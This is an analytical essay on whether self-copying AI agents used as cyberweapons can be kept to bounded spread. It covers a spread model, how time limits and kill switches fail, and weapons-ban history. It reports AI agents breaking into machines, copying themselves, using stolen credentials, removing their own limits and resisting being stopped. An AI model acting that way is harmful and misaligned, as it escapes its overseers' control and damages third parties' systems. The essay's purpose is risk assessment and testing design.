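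None of these researchers reports a self-copying AI agent loose on the internet. The best-documented highly autonomous attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Guan and colleagues report that an AI agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six critical points in each campaign. But those people chose the targets, and the agent didn't copy itself. The attack is therefore better evidence that attackers will use agents than that anyone will lose control of one that spreads.

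The lack of a case in the wild is only mildly reassuring, because researchers first demonstrated the whole process in the spring of 2026, from breaking in to making a copy that attacks again. There has been little time for a real case to occur or for anyone to recognise one.

### What experts expect the damage to be

Even a poor forecast of spread might be acceptable if the damage were bound to be small. The best attempt to estimate the damage is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper combines its own model of the risk with a survey of security experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

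They asked about worms that destroy or scramble data, and focused on what they call elite exploits, which are attacks that work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and need no mistake by the victim. Making one is much harder than any other part of building such a worm. The respondents considered a world in which the best AI models enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make such an exploit in three months, and anyone can download those models without safeguards.

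Under that assumption, the median respondent thought a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as likely as without the AI help. Median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, which covers only the first major attack, the AI help adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage.

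Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti warn readers to trust only the order of magnitude of these figures. They ran the survey between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative.

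The survey also concerned AI as a tool for writing worms. A hacker might use a model to make an elite exploit and then release a worm with fixed logic and no AI inside it. The estimates therefore exclude any extra damage from logic generated at run time, as well as its drawbacks for the attacker, such as the five days the Toronto worm needed to reach half of a small network.

Past worms suggest that the total damage depends heavily on details the user may not have thought about. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, but think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its creators had accidentally included a way to switch it off. Without that accident, they might have done far more harm with the same intentions.

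Halstead and Righetti believe that NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, while Kaminska and colleagues took its lack of a target check as a sign that the attackers wanted it to spread. If Halstead and Righetti are right, a capable state failed to foresee how a fixed program would spread, which is a reason to doubt that a state would do better with an AI agent. If Kaminska and colleagues are right, NotPetya shows only that some attackers don't care about containing the damage.

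### What a promise of bounded spread would require

A user who wants to promise that an agent's spread will stay bounded has to estimate R for the place of release. It helps to break R into parts:

R = m × v × p

Here m is the number of machines each copy attacks before something stops it, v is the share of those machines with a weakness the agent can use, and p is the chance that an attack on such a machine produces a working copy.

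The Toronto experiment gives a rough value for p. The worm took control in 44 per cent of its attempts and copied itself in 88 per cent of those cases, so p was about 0.39. The researchers had planted a weakness in every machine, so v was 1, and three attempts per copy were enough to push R above 1. If only one machine in 100 had a usable weakness, each copy would have to attack about 260 machines to do the same. An agent that needs hundreds of steps for every target might well get caught before it attacked that many.

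The same agent could therefore have an R far below 1 on a well-kept network and far above it on a neglected one. The user has some influence over m, for instance by choosing a closed network, and can measure p in a laboratory. It is harder to estimate v, which a scan can establish for a fixed worm because it depends only on the machines, but which for an agent also depends on what attacks the agent will devise when it reaches them. If a user estimates R at 0.6 in the belief that one machine in 100 is vulnerable, but two in 100 are, the true R is 1.2.

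Measuring R directly takes a lot of observations if it is close to 1. Assume that copies reproduce independently and at random, as in the simplest model. To be 95 per cent confident that R is below 1, a tester has to watch roughly

2.7 × R/(1 − R)²

copies and count their offspring. That means about 54 copies if R is really 0.8, about 240 if it is 0.9 and about 27,000 if it is 0.99. The 15 Toronto runs together produced some 300 copies, so such a test is within reach for an agent with an R of 0.9 or less. But the tester would have to count later generations as well as the first, in case R rises as copies learn from one another, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. The result would apply only to networks like the one in the test.

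An agent's choice of targets has to be tested separately, and none of these experiments on spread did that. Guan and colleagues told their worm to take whatever it could, and they mention only in passing that a state might combine such a worm with a way of telling targets apart. In Palisade's tests, the researchers chose every target in advance. The agents made only smaller decisions themselves. For example, some downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying the one they had, though nobody had suggested this.

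A proper test would mix military targets with machines the agent must leave alone, such as imitation hospital systems, and count the mistakes. An agent spreading as widely as Stuxnet would need an error rate of no more than one in two million. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the tester would have to see the agent encounter about six million civilian machines without a mistake. A fixed condition like the one in Stuxnet's payload needs far less testing because a reviewer can read it.

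A record of successful forecasts would come closest to settling the question. Independent testers could build many different networks, some patched and actively defended, and keep their details from the agent's user. Before each release, the user would write down the largest number of machines the agent would reach and the kinds of machine it would not damage. If the agent stayed within those limits on 300 unfamiliar networks in a row, the user could claim with 95 per cent confidence that such forecasts fail less than once in 100 releases on similar networks. That would be solid support for judging each use separately, even for agents that write their own attacks.

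If the agent broke its limits on networks that looked just like those where it had obeyed them, more careful review would not help. The user could not put an upper limit on the attack's effects, for the same reason that Japan's planners could not before Zhejiang. The central factual claim in the argument for prohibition would then be true of agents as well as germs.

The experiments so far have measured what agents can do, but not how well their users can predict it. Until someone tests that, a user can honestly promise limited spread only if something other than the agent limits it, as the edge of the network did in Toronto. A military network that really is closed may meet this condition, although Stuxnet's makers also targeted a closed network and their worm spread far beyond it. Nobody can yet make that promise for an agent released onto the open internet, and the case for prohibition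 is stronger there.

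## Whether time limits and off switches work after control is lost

A user who cannot predict how far an agent will spread might still be able to rely on it to stop after a set time. The case for built-in limits depends on this, and on the limit working when nobody is there to check it. Armies have put timers in mines and bomblets for decades, and some computer worms have had expiry dates or off switches, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how such limits fail.

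### Timers in the Gulf War

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense put the reliability of their timers at 99.99 per cent, which would have left about 12 mines unexploded. *Military Operations* (2002), by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that a company clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors after the war found 1,977 unexploded mines.

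The Department of Defense rejected this count. It pointed out that the company claimed to have found 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although American artillery had fired only 432. GAO could not explain the discrepancy. It replied that the department had offered no figures of its own, and that the head of the department's mine programme had visited the clearance operation and thought its records accurate.

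Either the count for RAAM mines is wrong or the artillery fired more than it recorded. But the company also reported 1,046 Gators, which are mines dropped by aircraft. The American services recorded dropping 116,770 of them. If the company identified the Gators correctly, at least 0.9 per cent failed, about 90 times the official rate. The true rate may have been several times higher, because GAO could get no counts for the other six sectors or for Iraq.

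The department supported its figure with proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years, none of which remained live. Yet the army warned soldiers in its 1998 field manual that 2 to 5 per cent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct. At that rate, between 2,400 and 5,900 of 118,000 mines would fail, so 1,977 in one sector is not surprising. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "live". A mine that never armed itself, or whose battery has died, is not live, but a deminer still has to deal with it.

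The Gulf War timers may have met the standard in Amended Protocol II, which allows up to 10 per cent of mines to fail to self-destruct. There is less evidence about the backup, a battery that runs down. Some of the company's former employees told GAO that, more than a year after the war, they had seen what they took to be Gators exploding with no apparent trigger. They suspected the desert heat. If they were right, a mine can still explode after its battery has run down.

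### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

The evidence is better for the M85, a small bomblet that artillery shells release by the dozen. It is designed to explode on landing, and a timer should destroy it if it doesn't. Many governments considered it the most reliable bomblet available. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled with it in 2006. At the three sites where they could work out how many bomblets had landed, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent had failed.

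| Munition | Claimed failure rate | Failures in tests | Failures in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator mine | 0.01% | No live mines left, according to the department | At least 0.9% |
| RAAM mine | 0.01% | More than 7% with a short timer, more than 10% with a long one | No reliable count |
| M85 bomblet | Under 1% | 1.1% to 2.3% | About 10% |

The M85's timer, like its impact fuse, works only if the bomblet has armed itself on the way down. King and colleagues found many duds that had been damaged as they left the shell, often because they were spinning too fast. The damage kept them from arming, which disabled both mechanisms at once. More bomblets therefore survive than a designer would expect if the fuse and timer failed separately. A shared fault of this kind also makes the backup in a mine less reliable.

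The tests missed much of this. In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 9,408 M85s onto a flat field of sand and gravel, and 1.11 per cent failed. On hard ground the impact fuse sets off nearly every bomblet, so the testers learned little about the timer. Israel's bomblets were also six or seven years older than Norway's. A stronger firing charge raised the failure rate in Norway from 0.92 to 1.47 per cent. Terrain also affects mines. GAO notes that 5 to 15 per cent of scattered mines come to rest on their edges, and that mines become less reliable on sand, slopes and snow.

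Duds that never armed can still explode. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds into cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. The researchers had expected to confirm some manufacturers' argument that most duds are harmless because they never armed.

Trust in a timer can also make soldiers less careful. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that British forces in Iraq in 2003 took less care with the M85 because they had heard that few would fail.

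Timers probably still help. The M85 failed much less often than American bomblets without timers, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the timer and how much from better manufacturing. The number of weapons matters as much as the failure rate. *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), a report by the mine-clearing charity Norwegian People's Aid, calculates that a failure rate of only 1 per cent would still have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. But those duds would not have multiplied, so each one a deminer destroyed would have reduced the total.

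### Stuxnet's expiry date

Stuxnet's makers gave it an expiry date of 24 June 2012, three years and a day after they released the first version that spread widely. Symantec found that the worm checked the date on each new computer before installing itself, and quit if the expiry date had passed.

Some of Stuxnet's ways of spreading had their own cutoff dates. *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, reports that one stopped working on 1 June 2011 and another checked that the date was before January 2030. The later date probably made little difference, because a copy that arrived that way would still have had to pass the date check at installation.

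The expiry date seems to have worked, but it came too late to prevent much. By then the worm had already infected about 100,000 computers, and defenders had known about it for two years. The check also relied on each computer's own clock, so the worm could still have infected a machine set to the wrong year.

Stuxnet's expiry date also did not remove the copies already in place. A Symantec manager explained in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the program would still run but would no longer copy itself to USB sticks. SecurityWeek reports that the Czech security company Kleissner & Associates found at least 153 infected machines in 2013 and 2014, nearly half of them in Iran, by acquiring two internet addresses that the worm used to contact its makers. The makers could once send the worm new code through those addresses, so an expired copy might still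 have been useful to whoever acquired the addresses first.

An older version of Stuxnet had a stop date of 4 July 2009, and Symantec was still finding dormant copies of it years later. A stop date also could not prevent others from exploiting the same Windows flaws. Higgins (2014), in *Stuxnet Exploits Still Alive & Well*, reported attacks through one of these flaws on some 19 million machines between November 2013 and June 2014.

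### WannaCry's accidental switch

WannaCry scrambled the files on infected computers and demanded $300 to restore them. It began to spread on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security company Sophos. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. Two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered the address on the day the attack began, without knowing that this would halt it.

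Mackenzie thinks the makers probably wanted to avoid detection rather than build an off switch. Researchers often run suspicious programs on isolated machines that imitate the internet and answer every request. An answer from a nonexistent address would therefore have suggested that someone was studying the worm.

The switch had a basic weakness as a safety device because a copy that could not reach the address kept running. Registering the address therefore did nothing for infected computers without an internet connection.

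A version that ignored the switch appeared within two days. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts by 12,481 versions of the worm to infect its customers' computers. The original accounted for only 40 of the attempts. All 2,725 versions that Mackenzie obtained bypassed the switch. Someone had apparently altered the finished program instead of rebuilding it from source code, which suggests that the original makers were not responsible.

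Luckily, the part that scrambled files was damaged in all 2,725 versions. A colleague of Mackenzie's suggested to SearchSecurity that incomplete copying between machines might have produced many of them, though the researchers had not seen this happen. The versions that lasted had no working off switch, so they could spread freely. Few people noticed them because their payload was also broken and they did no obvious damage.

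The switch still works on the original worm. Hankins said it prevented about 60 million attacks on people's files in June 2019 alone, so somebody has to keep the address running for as long as old copies survive.

### Conficker after its makers left

Conficker, a worm that first appeared in 2008, shows how long such a program can last when its makers lose control of it and nobody else can switch it off. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates that it infected between 7 and 15 million computers. A group of companies led by Microsoft then shut down the network through which its makers sent it commands. Dark Reading (2012) reports that about 6.5 million machines had the worm at that point and 1.7 million still had it at the end of 2011. It was still spreading by itself, mainly through weak or stolen passwords.

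Six years after the shutdown, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, still found nearly a million infected machines, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. The decline seems to have slowed. About three quarters of the machines dropped out of the counts in the first two years or so, but only about 40 per cent of the rest did in the next three. The counts probably come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that the last machines to recover would be the ones nobody maintains.

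Cutting off Conficker's makers was still worthwhile because it stopped them from using millions of computers for new attacks. But it did not stop the worm, which could spread without their instructions.

### When one copy survives

If an army lays N mines and the time limits fail on a fraction f of them, fN mines remain active. That number cannot grow, because mines do not copy themselves. A program that copies itself can regain its numbers even if the limit fails in only one copy. Suppose 999 of 1,000 copies stop on schedule. If the remaining copy and its descendants double in number every day, there will be 1,024 copies after ten days, more than before the limit took effect.

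A more reliable limit therefore helps much less against a worm than against mines. The table starts with a million mines and a million copies of a worm, again on the assumption that the surviving copies double daily.

| Share of limits that fail | Average number left, mines or copies | Days until there are a million copies again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 13 |
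| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 |

If the time limit fails one tenth as often, it permanently cuts the number of leftover mines by nine tenths, but it delays the worm's return by only about three days.

This comparison assumes that the surviving copies can still spread. If their reproduction number, R, is well below 1, they will soon die out, and the failure is not much worse than a dud mine. Defenders can therefore make up for an unreliable limit by patching most machines before it takes effect.

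It also assumes that the surviving copy passes on its fault. Suppose all copies have the same expiry date, and one keeps running because its computer's clock is wrong. Any copies it makes will stop when they reach a computer with the right date. But if it keeps running because its code has lost the expiry date, every copy descended from it will lack the date too. The leftover Stuxnet copies apparently did not start a new outbreak, whereas the altered versions of WannaCry copied themselves millions of times without the switch.

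Such a fault is more likely in a large outbreak. If one copy in ten million loses its limit through a copying error, an outbreak of 100,000 copies has about a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one copy without a limit, and an outbreak of ten million has a 63 per cent chance.

People can also remove the limit deliberately, as somebody did with WannaCry. An AI agent might remove its own limit, since the worm that Guan and colleagues tested could rewrite its own code. There is also evidence that some AI models resist being stopped.

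### What a user can still take away

Limits outside the agent are much less vulnerable to this problem. A copy that loses its timer can run for longer, but losing code does not give it, or the copies it makes, a password, a processor or an AI model. If every copy has to use a model on one company's servers, the company can close the account and stop all of them at once, including any with broken timers.

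It also matters whether an attack continues or stops by default. WannaCry kept going unless it received a signal to stop. An attack that depends on expiring credentials stops unless they are renewed, so a broken connection ends it once they expire.

These limits can still fail if the agent finds a substitute for what it has lost. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and an agent cut off from one company's model might get access to another's. Closing one account is much easier than cleaning a million computers, but the company has to notice the agent and be willing to cut it off.

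Some expert opinion supports keeping models on their developers' servers. Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and forecasters how release policies would affect the danger from worms if AI could help many more hackers write powerful attacks. The median respondent in both groups thought there would be less risk if developers kept the model on their own servers with safeguards than if they let anyone download it without safeguards. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less, and some noted that skilled attackers could probably get round the safeguards. The question was about people who misuse a model, so the answers are only indirect evidence about agents that nobody controls.

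With an open-weight model, the user may have no access or funding left to cut off. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment ran such a model on machines it had captured. Outside the laboratory, a worm like that would need no account with an AI company, and other people would pay for its processors and electricity. Only the owners of those machines could stop it, one machine at a time, and many of the Conficker worm's victims had still not removed it after six years.

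A careful user could avoid this by choosing a model that runs on a company's servers. But anyone who captured a copy of the agent could try to connect it to an open-weight model. That would be harder than editing out WannaCry's switch, and the agent might work less well with a weaker model. Connecting it to one would become easier as open-weight models improved.

The case for built-in limits is therefore strong for agents that cannot copy themselves, because a failed limit leaves one agent running, much like a dud mine. The case is reasonably good for agents that can copy themselves but cannot work without something the user controls. For agents that carry their own model and run it on other people's computers, a timer may only postpone the problem.

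### A test for limits

Testers of mines and bomblets can count how many fail, but a single failure makes a low rate much harder to prove. King and colleagues calculate that, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester must drop about 3,000 bomblets if none fail and 4,742 if one does. A large sample isn't enough by itself. Norway's test of 9,408 M85 bomblets gave a fairly precise failure rate, but only for flat gravel.

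Testing individual copies is an impractical way to show that a limit is reliable enough for a large outbreak. Suppose a user expects up to 100,000 copies and will accept a 1 per cent chance that any of them loses its limit. The failure rate per copy could then be no higher than one in ten million, and a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that.

A better test would treat each outbreak as a single trial and assume that some timers will fail. The tester would release the agent on a closed network, remove the timer from several copies, and then withdraw whatever the limit depends on, such as credentials or access to the model. The agent would pass only if every copy stopped and none became active again. The tester would need to keep watching for perhaps 20 doubling times, long enough for one surviving copy to become about a million if the network had room.

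As with forecasts of spread, about 300 passes in a row on different networks would support a claim that the limit fails in fewer than one release in 100. The networks should include the conditions most likely to defeat the limit:

- computers with the wrong date;
- machines that lose their connection and later regain it;
- forgotten passwords that the agent could find and use;
- processors powerful enough to run an open-weight model.

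The required number of trials should depend on how much harm surviving copies of the agent could do. A 1 per cent chance of failure might be acceptable for an agent that can damage only one kind of military equipment, but it would be far too high for one that can wipe any computer it reaches.

The user should also give a copy of the agent to a separate team of programmers and ask them to make it run without the limit. Random trials cannot replace this test, because people who want to remove a limit will look for its weakest point. Somebody took no more than two days to produce a version of WannaCry that ignored its off switch. A limit that withstood a skilled team for several months would be a large improvement, although an enemy who captured the agent could keep trying for longer.

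## Whether states keep bans and limits on such weapons

Sceptics say that a ban on self-spreading agents, or a rule requiring them to expire, would restrain only careful states, which might have avoided the weapon anyway, while other states would still use it. The history of the bans on germ weapons and anti-personnel mines partly supports this view. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on germ weapons for at least 17 years, and five European countries have recently left the ban on anti-personnel mines.

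### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids making and keeping germ weapons, and signed it in April 1972. From 1973 it expanded its germ weapons programme, using Biopreparat as cover, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made real vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992, and in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) he put the programme's staff at about 60,000 at its peak. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war. Historians have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but few doubt that this was the largest such programme any country has run.

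Alibek says that he and his colleagues believed the United States was cheating too and that Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. Neither country admitted inspectors, so nobody could prove them wrong. The ban may even have made biological weapons more attractive to Soviet planners, since a country that secretly kept them would be unmatched.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. People downwind fell ill over the following days and weeks, and at least 66 died.

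Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. When the United States raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, the Soviet government repeated this explanation. Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's renunciation, found their account plausible.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. They published their findings with colleagues in 1993. Damage to the lymph nodes in the chest showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Many also had bleeding in the gut, which had made the official story easier to believe, but the bacteria had probably reached the gut through the blood.

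Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line on 2 April, and contaminated meat would not have produced a pattern that matched the wind.

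President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party during the 1979 anthrax outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it. After the accident, the Soviet government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk instead of giving it up.

### What inspections could have changed

Other members of the Convention that suspected a violation could ask the Soviet Union for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but they had no right to send anyone to Sverdlovsk. The decisive evidence came from individuals who took risks, including the two pathologists and Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and gave an insider's account of the programme.

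British and American experts then got permission to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense in a vaccine institute, including a chamber apparently built for explosions, but their hosts denied everything. The visits strengthened a suspicion that a defector had already supported with details. Without him, the experts might not have known which buildings to ask to see.

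Iraq is a better test of inspections, because UN inspectors had much stronger powers there after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq still hid its germ weapons programme until 1995, when the inspectors pressed it about tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Inspections don't make cheating impossible, but Iraq's programme came to light after four years, compared with 17 for the Soviet Union's.

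Members of the Convention negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Syria nonetheless used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013.

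A ban can survive an enormous violation if the other members don't want the weapon back. The United States did not rebuild its germ weapons arsenal when it learned the size of the Soviet one, and no government openly keeps such weapons today. Sceptics are right, however, that the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union, the state that most wanted germ weapons, and that the best-known renunciation, by the United States, came before the treaty existed.

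### Leaving the mine ban

The European countries that left the Ottawa Convention did so lawfully. A member's withdrawal takes effect six months after it notifies the United Nations, unless it is at war at that point. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) dates the notices to 27 June 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 July for Finland and 20 August for Poland. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

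The Baltic and Polish defence ministers had explained their reasons for leaving the Convention in March 2025. In a joint statement, they said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Russia had never joined the Convention. Estonia's minister said at the time that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines (Euronews, 2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), however, reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing them.

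Under the Convention, a member that is already at war stays bound until the war ends. This rule is meant to keep governments from dropping the ban just when it matters, but it can also give them a reason to leave before a war starts. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality* that Russia's neighbours saw Ukraine caught in this position and left while they lawfully could.

Delval and Rogers, who work at an Estonian defence institute, also describe how mines helped Russia in Ukraine. In 2023 dense minefields formed part of a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, which slowed Ukrainian units and helped to defeat their summer offensive. But this evidence covers landmines in general. The Ottawa Convention allows anti-vehicle mines, so a country can stay in it and still use mines to stop tanks. The argument for leaving has to rest on what anti-personnel mines add, and the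 evidence from 2023 does not separate their effect from that of anti-vehicle mines.

Critics of the withdrawals say that anti-personnel mines add little, and Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* (2025) cites reports that they are no longer effective in modern war. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and at least 22 member states objected mainly because of the danger to civilians, and Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records an appeal by 101 Nobel laureates. The danger to civilians is the stronger objection because it holds even if the mines work. A country that mines its own border puts its own farmers at risk after the war. Estonia and its neighbours have tried to reduce this danger by planning to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts.

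The other members responded mildly. At their meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback, according to Abramson. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. The departing states were NATO members with many allies at the meeting, and some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns.

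### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but Ukraine could not leave in the same way because under the Convention no withdrawal could take effect during the war. Ukraine therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the Convention from 17 July, according to the United Nations' official notice, *Ukraine* (2025). In its *Statement of the MFA of Ukraine on the Decision to Withdraw* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Russia's mass use of the mines had created an "asymmetric advantage" for the aggressor and argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when Ukraine joined.

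International law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's argument is hard to sustain, because the Convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war, and a war cannot be the kind of change that excuses a member from it. The other members agreed that the Convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", but they cannot enforce that view and still count Ukraine as a member.

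UN News (2025) reports that *Landmine Monitor* found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones had apparently dropped. If Ukraine did use these mines, it may have started before it announced the suspension. A ban is hardest to keep when a government is fighting for its survival against an enemy that uses the weapon, and Ukraine seems not to have kept this one.

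The Convention has held up better elsewhere. It had 166 members before the five left, and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, bringing the total to 162, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026). Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Global Rift, citing *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Governments that would never have laid mines would not have owned that many, so the ban must have changed the behaviour of some governments that would otherwise have been less careful.

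The Convention also affected countries that never joined. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the United States exported no mines for 32 years until it gave some to Ukraine in 2024, though that moratorium began before the Convention. Abramson knows of only one American use since the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint is now weakening. On 2 December 2025, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy that lifts geographic limits and lets commanders decide where to use mines that expire.

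Other countries don't join at all because they fear they would be the only ones to comply. Armenia said in 1997 that it supported the ban but would join only if its neighbours showed the same commitment, and the UN's disarmament office still lists that as Armenia's position (UNODA, 2025).

### What the Geneva conference agreed

There is not yet a treaty on autonomous weapons for states to keep or break. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, campaigners counted 98 of the 128 member states as wanting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push, Jurist reports.

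*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text changed through the last night of negotiations, though Løvold favours a treaty. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

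Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to Løvold, helped Russia weaken the text throughout.

Governments committed to very little when they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft it and will also recommend whether it should be binding. No government has promised to accept any particular rule, or even that there will be one. Because the group needs consensus, a single state can block a sentence, the whole text or its legal force. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, but the only progress is that states now have a text to write and a date for finishing it.

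Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as Canada did with mines. Talks under the convention had produced only modest limits on mines when Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments in October 1996 to sign a complete ban within 14 months. In December 1997, 122 countries signed one, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The same three would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way. Their absence would matter more than it did for mines, because so much of the most advanced work on AI happens in the United States and China.

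Separately from the Geneva talks, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal covers AI in general, so it could apply to a runaway commercial agent, which the Geneva talks would not cover. But so far it is a set of principles, and the G20 includes the United States and Russia.

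### When a ban holds

These cases suggest four conditions that affect whether a ban holds: how much the weapon endangers its user's own side, how useful it is in war, how easily others can check compliance, and how many people can make it. The first three fit into a simple inequality. A state has reason to break a ban when

V > S + pL

V is the weapon's military value compared with the best lawful alternative. S is the harm the state expects the weapon to do to its own side. The chance of getting caught is p, and L is what the state loses if it is caught.

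Most governments keep the ban on germ weapons, even though p is small, because for them V is low and S is high. Soviet planners apparently saw a high V and thought they could manage S, and without inspectors pL was too small to stop them. Poland and the Baltic states withdrew openly, so p was already 1 and inspections would not have kept them in the treaty. L was small because their allies only expressed regret.

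The fourth condition matters because a ban has to hold for every possible maker. If each of five makers has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, and they decide independently, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody breaks it that year. With 100 makers, the chance falls to 13 per cent. A single violation is also more serious with a self-spreading weapon, which may harm everybody, than with mines laid along one border.

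| Weapon | Danger to own side | Military value | Ease of checking | Possible makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germs | High if contagious | Low for most states | Poor | Many states, some groups |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Moderate | Fairly good with inspectors | Many states, some groups |
| Anti-personnel mines | Low at first, high for civilians later | Disputed, highest for states that fear invasion | Good for use, poor for hidden stocks | Almost anyone |
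| Self-copying AI agents | High for connected countries | Uncertain | Poor for possession, fair for use | Many |

### How AI agents compare

Self-copying agents endanger their users because attackers and victims run much the same software. NotPetya spread back to Russia, and an agent that invents its own attacks would be harder to keep out. But criminal gangs have long written ransomware that stops if a computer's language settings include Russian. A state could add a similar check, though an agent might not follow it. The danger also varies between countries. North Korea has few computers on the open internet and would lose much less than the United States or China. This danger therefore favours a ban among the richest states but does little to deter an isolated one.

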